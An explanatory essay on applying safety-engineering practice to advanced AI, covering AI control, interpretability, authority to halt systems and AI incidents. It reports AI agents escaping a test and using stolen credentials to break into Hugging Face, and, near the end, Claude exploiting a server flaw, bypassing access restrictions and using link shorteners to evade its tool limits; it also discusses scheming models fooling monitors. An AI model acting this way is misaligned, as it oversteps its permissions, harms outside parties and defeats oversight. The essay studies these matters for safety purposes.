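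Still, some narrow tasks avoid the problem. Another reader suggested using AI that is superhuman at mathematical proofs but can do little else. The theorem is an exact specification, and a fairly small program can check the proof, so engineers have to understand the checker, not the AI. A third reader proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can make a switch extremely dependable even if they can't predict the AI it turns off. As with Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, the four conditions then apply to a simple component alongside the AI. The switch helps only if somebody recognises the danger in time and the AI isn't running somewhere else.

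The larger difficulty is economic. An AI that can run a company by itself for years would be worth vastly more than one that needs a checker for everything it does, so Byrnes expects companies to build it. A reader who had worked on large cloud systems wrote that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. Engineers also have to leave out any feature that isn't simple enough to prove correct. The same reader expected competitors to overtake any company that seriously pursued such reliability.

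### Many copies of one AI

A developer would probably run many copies of an AGI. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that this could make safety easier, because engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable components, and people have long built reliable institutions from unreliable people. The reader imagined that 99.9 per cent of the copies are aligned, or that all of them are aligned 99.9 per cent of the time.

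Suppose three copies vote on every action, and each independently makes a dangerous choice 1 time in 1,000. A dangerous action goes ahead only if at least two of them choose it, and the probability of that is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million.

But 99.9 per cent could instead mean that the developers are 99.9 per cent sure that training gave the model acceptable aims. Every copy would have the same aims, so if the training went wrong, all three would vote for the dangerous action. The risk would be 1 in 1,000 however many copies voted.

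Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* gives an example relevant to AI control, the search for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to subvert them. A technology company can protect itself against a spy by having a randomly chosen employee review each software change, since 90 per cent of the staff are very unlikely to be spies. Having a copy of an AI review its changes doesn't give the same protection if the AI is a consistent schemer, because the copy is a schemer too.

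Copies will also make some independent mistakes, because they work on different tasks and read different things. Voting should catch many of those mistakes, but it gives little protection against a fault in the copies' shared aims, the failure that worries Byrnes most.

### Testing as capability grows

Byrnes thinks gradual progress in AI would not solve the safety problem, even though it would let developers test each version and fix what goes wrong before moving on to the next. Gradual progress would still end with millions of AGIs that think very fast, learn continually and can coordinate to restructure the world, and no safe test environment resembles that. Similarly, somebody who feared that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere would gain little by testing bombs with a tenth of its power, then two tenths, and so on, because every test would go well until one ignited the atmosphere.

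This is right if each test shows only whether the atmosphere caught fire. But physicists who understood how such a fire spreads could measure how close each explosion came to starting one, and stop before they reached the limit. Gradual progress is therefore more useful to people who have a theory to compare the results with, and it also gives developers time to find one. They can learn from small failures, such as the unauthorised access in Anthropic's hacking tests. However, gradual progress wouldn't reveal an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, because the AI would pass all the earlier tests.

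Tests also go out of date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers on trustworthy language processing, cites a proof by Bakman and colleagues that fixed tests examining only a model's inputs and outputs can't guarantee that the model will remain aligned after an update. Two models can give identical answers and still differ inside, so the same further training might change them in different ways. A company can repeat its tests after each update, but if an AGI learned continually, as Byrnes expects, there would never be a finished version to test.

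### One opaque part

Redwood Research has a different reason for doubting that safety engineering is the best template for AI safety. In an aeroplane or a chemical plant, accidents generally come from unexpected interactions between components, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. An AI system may have few components that people designed: a model, some tools and a little software to connect them. Much of the danger comes from the model, the part people understand least. Safety engineers also seldom face an adversary, whereas Redwood Research worries largely about models that work against their safeguards.

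It draws a closer comparison with how companies protect themselves from their own staff. A bank has to let tellers handle money and still stop them from stealing it. A software company can give its engineers a limited set of commands that covers their usual work and require a colleague's approval for anything else. Developers can restrict a model in the same way, and they can also watch it constantly and offer it realistic but fake opportunities to misbehave. But they know less about a model's possible motives than a bank knows about its tellers' motives.

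Our limited understanding of AI is a good reason to doubt that a fault tree will find the worst problems, because an analyst needs to know how each part can fail before drawing the tree. But it isn't a good reason to ignore safety engineers. Redwood Research thinks they are probably the most methodical of the specialists it considers at arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. By contrast, companies mostly judge their protection against insiders with checklists, common sense and a few attempts to defeat it.

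The opaque part also needn't lead to Byrnes's conclusion. If safeguards can work against a hostile model, developers have less need to understand it, and much of the work becomes security practice. But Byrnes's AI is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, and it can't do them very quickly if it needs approval for anything unusual.

### Alchemy or engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*). They consider aligning such an AI closer to alchemy than to engineering. Alchemists sometimes got useful results from their recipes, but they had no sound theory of which recipes could work. AI developers can likewise train a model to behave better without knowing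 why the training worked. Without such a theory, a safety engineer could require general precautions but couldn't calculate whether the next model would be dangerous.

Critics object to this way of arguing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers vague theory, illustrated with long parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. Kraus's (2025) review of the book has a milder title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

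The complaint also applies to the comparison with alchemy. Chemistry eventually replaced alchemy, but the comparison can't show how far AI research has come along a similar path. It does include a claim that evidence could refute, that nobody can use knowledge of a model's internals to predict what it will do in new conditions.

### Whether interpretability has supplied a predictive model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a neural network performs. If they succeeded completely, engineers might be able to calculate an AI's behaviour from its parts, as they did with the sensor.

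The translation method from Anthropic is one of the more impressive results of 2026. The researchers made copies of a model and trained one to describe the original's internal numbers in words, and another to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the better the description. The researchers then tried the method on a version of Claude they had trained to have a hidden motive, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor with the translations identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data behind it. Without the translations, the auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

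That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The translations sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, and the method takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field in November and found that researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model makes it safer. Existing methods explain only a fraction of what models do, so a team that finds no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place. Some of the more detailed methods also need a great deal of computation. One can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

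Interpretability tools are also vulnerable to distribution shift. Researchers can steer a model by adding to its internal activations, for example to make it less inclined to flatter people, but the effect often weakens on tasks that differ from those used to develop the method. A safety engineer would call this a hidden failure, because no error message appears when it happens.

Even tiny networks are hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to understand networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. The sensor's engineers would not have wanted to launch with a theory that others were still revising.

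Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in a blog post that neural networks may be much easier to understand than they look. One example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed muddled, but Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that cars and cats have in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

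Engineers don't need to understand every detail of a machine, so Hilton's figure is less damning than it sounds. They could predict how the solar probe's sensor would behave from a few properties of its materials, without tracking each atom. AI researchers don't yet know whether a similarly short description of a model exists. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. It is certainly not sufficient, since knowing how a model refuses a request doesn't settle which requests it should refuse. It may be unnecessary where tests closely resemble use, as they did for boilers, but this reasoning doesn't apply under distribution shift.

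Two leading interpretability teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why models misbehaved in real incidents.

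Part of the reason is that an easier source of information for developers, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Engineers cannot yet use interpretability to predict an AI's performance from its parts. Interpretability has helped more with testing, because evaluators can now record some of what happens inside a model as well as whether it passed. Byrnes wants tests to produce this kind of data, but also wants a prediction to compare it with. It would be stronger evidence of progress if a team examined a model's insides and correctly predicted how often it would misbehave in a setting unlike any of its tests.

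## Who has the authority to stop an unsafe system

Researchers who find a dangerous flaw fulfil their duty by reporting it truthfully. A practising engineer who finds the same flaw may also have to refuse to approve the system, and may be able to keep it out of use. This power matters most when nobody can predict how a machine will behave, because somebody must then decide on weak evidence whether to run it.

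### Where the power to refuse comes from

Codes of ethics give engineers a duty to protect the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body for licensed engineers, requires its members to hold public safety "paramount". If somebody overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. A manager can still ignore the notice, and expulsion is about the harshest penalty the society can impose on a member.

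Where the law requires a licensed engineer to seal a design, the engineer can hold up the project by withholding the seal, and may lose the licence for sealing a design carelessly. In 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods had doubled the load on some of the connections, and nobody had calculated whether those connections would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

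Most American states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products from licensing, so the people who design aircraft and rockets usually don't need a licence. An AI company's staff would probably fall under the same exemption. States sometimes narrow the exemption after an accident. In 2018, excessive gas pressure caused fires and explosions in homes across the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts and killed one person. The gas company had planned its pipe work without a review by a licensed engineer, and Massachusetts soon required such reviews.

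Independent assessors can refuse to endorse a safety case, but this stops a project only if the customer, a regulator or the law requires their endorsement. Assessors also need to check the evidence before endorsing a safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had supported the safety case without reading the reports it relied on.

Regulators have the most power. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Nothing had broken, and the commission didn't have to prove that an accident was coming.

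### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles even though it employed many safety staff. The night before Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints had performed badly on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, and one told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection, NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven astronauts died.

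The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, led by William Rogers, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference with Thiokol. At the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the safety office reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. The commission recommended a new safety office that would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority across the agency.

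NASA created the office, but the second accident was similar. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people accept a departure from the design because nothing terrible happened last time. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers declined to get them. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts.

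The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the meetings this time but had been passive. They depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, and the headquarters office wrote safety policy without running the safety work. The board also criticised the fact that engineers had to show that Columbia was unsafe, when they would normally have to show that a spacecraft is safe. They could hardly show that it was unsafe without the photographs.

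The board recommended a technical authority, funded from headquarters, that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA reorganised, and in 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their objections and decided to launch. Neither official appealed, partly because the crew could have sheltered in the space station, and Discovery returned safely. This was better than in 1986 or 2003 because the person who accepted the risk knew about the objections and publicly answered for the decision. Safety staff were now heard, but the final decision still belonged to Griffin, who was also responsible for the schedule.

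### The Navy's submarines

The Columbia board used the US Navy's submarine programmes as a comparison. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, and a Navy inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had used a new ultrasonic technique to inspect 145 of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on condition that the inspections didn't delay the ship. About 14 per cent of the inspected joints were substandard, and if the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

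The Navy therefore already had a suitable test, and the results should have worried anyone who extrapolated them to the rest of the ship, but no rule kept the ship in port until somebody had dealt with them. Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a submarine certification programme that divides authority between three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority accepts. A third group checks that the work has been done and that there is evidence someone else can verify, such as a measurement or a test record, rather than just an engineer's assurance that a joint is fine.

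From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now. It has lost only one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Luck can't explain a difference that large, but not all of it is due to SUBSAFE. Several of the earlier submarines sank after collisions, which the programme doesn't try to prevent, and submarines also improved in many other ways.

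SUBSAFE deliberately covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It is also vulnerable to dishonesty. A metallurgist at a foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls falsified strength tests for decades and pleaded guilty in 2021.

The board also admired the Navy's separate programme for submarine reactors, where managers had to look for dissenting opinions and examine a decision more critically if nobody disagreed. That programme had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger.

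### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley developed the theory of high-reliability organisations by studying Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They wanted to find out how people do dangerous and complicated work with so few accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop flight operations. In a well-known story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and praised the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

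Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such observations into advice for managers. One of their principles is to let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. Airlines learned this from accidents such as a 1978 crash near Portland, Oregon. A United Airlines crew circled while the captain worked on a landing gear problem. The others knew that fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people, and airlines began training junior crew to speak up and captains to listen.

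It is less clear how much of carrier practice an AI company could use. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft all day, so people soon find out whether a rule works, and a needless halt may waste only minutes. AI researchers are often doing something new, and a needless halt to a large training run may cost a great deal. Copying a burdensome rule that doesn't fit the work could do harm, because staff would learn to get round it and might then treat useful rules the same way. But a rule that anyone may stop a test when they see something alarming is easy to write, and people can follow it without understanding the model.

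### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

In 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the worst incident of 2026 didn't involve a release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

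Months earlier, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which took this account from The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the employees were in much the same position as Columbia's engineers. They had noticed that the organisation was missing information, and the people who could get it were also responsible for the schedule.

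*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. So its executives had the authority to stop, but they used it only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting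 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job.

The researchers gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed he had senior support, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked to have this access removed, and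 that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Other reports make the case harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The two sides disagree about whether clear rules existed at the time, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the rules and the messages. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could have frightened other staff into silence, as the three researchers said they feared.

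David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit those companies.

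Resignation is often the only way an employee without sign-off power can refuse. It works best when the company can't easily replace the person or when the public pays attention, but it removes the people most likely to notice the next unmonitored test. The engineers who objected at Thiokol stayed. This didn't stop the launch, but the commission could question them afterwards. Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense the less authority safety staff have, because staff who can hold up a test or a release would lose that power by leaving.

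### What a code, a reporting line or a law would have changed

A professional code would probably not have protected the three researchers. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to report dangers to an appropriate authority, but it also forbids them to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code allows it. Both sides could therefore have cited the code. A code would have been more useful if OpenAI had already adopted one with rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules in their letter.

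An independent reporting line would have done more, especially for the two employees who warned about monitoring. They could have worked for an office that the Safety and Security Committee paid and supervised, and whose agreement was required before any test could start. The executives could still have argued that the schedule mattered, but they would have had to persuade someone who wasn't responsible for meeting it. The committee could also have reviewed any dismissal of the office's staff. It might have approved all three dismissals, but the remaining staff would have had more reason to trust the decision.

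Legal protection is patchy. The United States has no single whistleblower law, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe several gaps. Most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, although many of the dangers that worry AI staff aren't illegal. The main laws and proposals are these:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
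|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Dangers that are "substantial and specific", among other things | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers | Risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' employees | "Substantial and specific" dangers, even if legal | Proposed in May 2025 |
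| Amendment to the annual defence bill | The same, plus contractors | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026 |

None of these would clearly have covered the three researchers. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't have legal protection. There is a reasonable case for that, since a company can't share much with its own staff if any of them may pass it to anyone who works on safety. But it means an employee who is too frank with evaluators such as METR has no protection, even though companies invite them in to check on safety.

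The proposed federal law would help more at an earlier stage, when an employee thinks a test is dangerous. The employee could report it to a government body without first having to find a law that the test broke. The law would protect employees who report, but the test would go ahead unless the government body had the power to stop it.

Congress may not act soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, but at the start of December it was still unclear what any AI legislation would look like, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

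### Whether a licence needs settled knowledge

The obvious objection to licensing AI safety staff is that a licence certifies mastery of settled knowledge, and AI safety has little of it. Software engineers have already debated this. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and the following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. An ACM task force that included Leveson reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software, although she had earlier pointed out that software engineers did not have to meet a requirement that applied to other engineers.

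The states' joint examining body went ahead with a software engineering exam in 2013. It held the exam five times, attracted 81 candidates, and withdrew it after April 2019. This record supports the ACM less than it appears to, because hardly any software engineers needed the licence to get a job. Few therefore had a reason to sit the exam, whether or not it tested the right things. The episode shows that a voluntary licence attracts few people, but it offers little evidence about a compulsory one.

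The objection still holds for exams. An exam on AI safety written in 2023 would have left out much of what mattered in 2026, and a licence based on it might have reassured the public without good reason. But a licence also makes a named person answerable, which doesn't require the field to agree on what an exam should cover. At about the time it opposed licensing, the ACM adopted a code of ethics under which software engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe. An engineer who doesn't understand a system can follow this rule by refusing to approve it.

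The steamboat inspectors of 1852 are a useful precedent because they had authority before anyone had a good theory of explosions. But they had a water-pressure test, and without it they might have approved unsafe boilers and condemned safe ones.

### Certifying the people who check AI

Governments have started with auditors of AI companies, whose work is easier to define than that of people who build models safely. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. The government thought certifying individual professionals was more promising than certifying their methods, because the methods were still changing, but that it was too early to start. Instead, it planned to bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and set aside £11 million for new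 assurance techniques.

California went further in September 2026 by passing two laws. One sets criteria for organisations that can assess AI systems and models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The other requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits after that (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group objected that national and international standards were still developing.

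The trade group's objection resembles the ACM's, and the 2029 date partly addresses it by leaving more than two years for standards to improve. A bigger limitation is that a registered auditor may check only whether a company follows its procedures, not whether its model is safe, because the laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registration also doesn't give auditors the power to hold up a release. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September also provides for external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings, but it is voluntary.

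### Authority before the methods are ready

Giving somebody the power to stop a system before good tests exist can delay safe releases needlessly. In an invented example, an independent office reviews 100 proposed releases, of which 2 are dangerous. Its tests are poor, so it catches only 1 of the 2 and wrongly flags 10 of the 98 safe ones. If the office can stop releases, it delays 11, 10 of them needlessly, and lets one dangerous release through.

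Stopping eleven releases to prevent one dangerous one is still worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than ten times as much harm as a needless delay, which it easily could. But managers would see that the office ordering the stops was wrong ten times out of eleven, and they would press for the right to overrule it. The office therefore needs research partly to keep its power, because better methods would reduce needless delays as well as catch more dangers.

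It could also begin with questions that people can already answer. SUBSAFE's inspectors judge only whether there is evidence that a submarine will keep the water out and can surface. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices that month for testing advanced AI agents, such as limiting their access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. A reviewer could refuse to let a test begin without evidence that these protections work. This might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, though OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened.

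No test for hidden and severe misalignment is as good as the water-pressure test, and the decision to stop a model depends heavily on who has to prove what. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models. According to Lau and colleagues, the government could ask a court to block a model only if officials could foresee that it was about to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped from its developer. Critics called this weaker than a rival bill, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would reconsider the thresholds.

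Under that draft, officials would have to prove that a system is dangerous, much as Columbia's engineers had to, using methods still too immature to prove that one is safe. Submarine builders have to produce evidence of safety before the submarine dives. Governments could apply the same rule to AI developers now, without waiting for better tests, but it might long delay the most capable models, because their developers may not have adequate evidence.

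## Which tasks in controlling advanced AI suit practice and which need research

Some tasks in controlling advanced AI resemble running a refinery much more than others do. Byrnes's four conditions help sort them: a known specification, a known environment, a model that predicts performance, and tests to compare with the prediction. The history of steam boilers suggests a fifth question, which is whether people can survive the failures and learn from them, as the river mechanics did.

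| Task | Known specification | Known environment | Predictive model | Useful tests | Survivable failures | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a software library can't crash | Yes | Yes, within stated limits | Yes | Yes | Usually | Practice |
| Running driverless taxis | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Practice, with research on odd situations |
| Reducing an AI failure that has good benchmarks | A benchmark stands in for one | Partly | No | Yes, for what they measure | Yes, in small models | Practice, once research has supplied the benchmark |
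| Letting AI agents use the web | Partly | No | No | Partly | So far | Practice to contain them, research to explain them |
| Overseeing AI more capable than its overseers | No | No | No | Doubtful | Perhaps not | Research first, with practice around the model |

Strictly, the fourth condition fails wherever the third does, because there is no prediction to compare with the test results. The table therefore shows under that condition only whether engineers can learn something useful from tests.

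### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Loupia reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) that the company calculates its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo puts the reduction at 82 per cent. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

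Waymo chose the method for that comparison, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

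Nobody can calculate from a car's neural networks how it will respond to every street, so driverless cars fail the third condition. Engineers have still been able to make them safer than human drivers, because minor crashes are common enough to measure and a crash rarely harms more than a few people. Engineers also made boilers safer by learning from accidents, but that took much longer and killed far more people.

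The record was less reassuring on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo said this caused no collisions or injuries. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

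An average over all roads can hide a hazard on one kind of road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that freeways make up 5 per cent of Waymo's miles, that human drivers crash at the same rate on every road, and that Waymo's cars are no safer than human drivers on freeways. If Waymo's cars crashed 86 per cent less often than human drivers on other roads, they would still crash 82 per cent less often overall.

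By November, Waymo already knew that freeway construction closures were a hazard. It had paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen incursions to the federal government. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) says the pattern continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The engineers had identified the hazard and tried to fix it, but they apparently had no model that could predict whether the fix would work at the next closure, where the cones, signs and lorries would be arranged differently, so they had to find out by driving.

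Even so, the Waymo case mostly supports treating safety as an engineering practice. A regulator used its power to stop the cars before anyone was hurt, and Waymo must now show that its system can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars may return to freeways. The company is still testing there with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can record failures without relying on the car to handle them safely. Research may help Waymo build a system that copes with unfamiliar closures, but no research was needed to keep the existing system off freeways.

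### Software with exact properties

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs had taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

The project could get specifications with little effort because programmers already test many libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. Fuzzing could never establish this by trying inputs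 one at a time, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but a computer checks them, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

This task meets all four conditions. "Never crash" is an exact requirement that applies to almost any program, the environment is a processor with documented instructions, and the proof predicts what the compiled code will do. A company could routinely carry out such proofs before using a library, as a refinery tests a valve before installing it.

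The proofs cover only what the specification covers. If a fuzzing test never calls some part of a library, it yields no proof about that part. More importantly, a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. The computer at the English chemical reactor didn't crash when it held the cooling water at a trickle, so a proof that it would never crash would have been correct but wouldn't have helped. Claude also checked the Linux version of zlib, a data-compression library, against its published standard. That result is stronger because the standard defines what the program should do. Most of what people ask of an AI system has no such standard.

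Companies that do formal verification report that writing proofs is no longer the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in selling those skills, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same experience from the customer's side. Succinct's staff had to check by hand that Claude's definitions matched the ideas in the original paper, and they spent most of their time making the definitions readable.

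Bugs can also occur in the unverified code that connects verified components to other software. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that bugs repeatedly appeared in this interface code over a decade of projects, while large verified components stayed free of them. Users and developers often found the interface bugs through ordinary review and testing. An AI company that put a verified program around a model would need to review and test the code connecting the two in the same way.

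### Agents that work around restrictions

Agents that act on the web have a much less definite specification. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in the summer.

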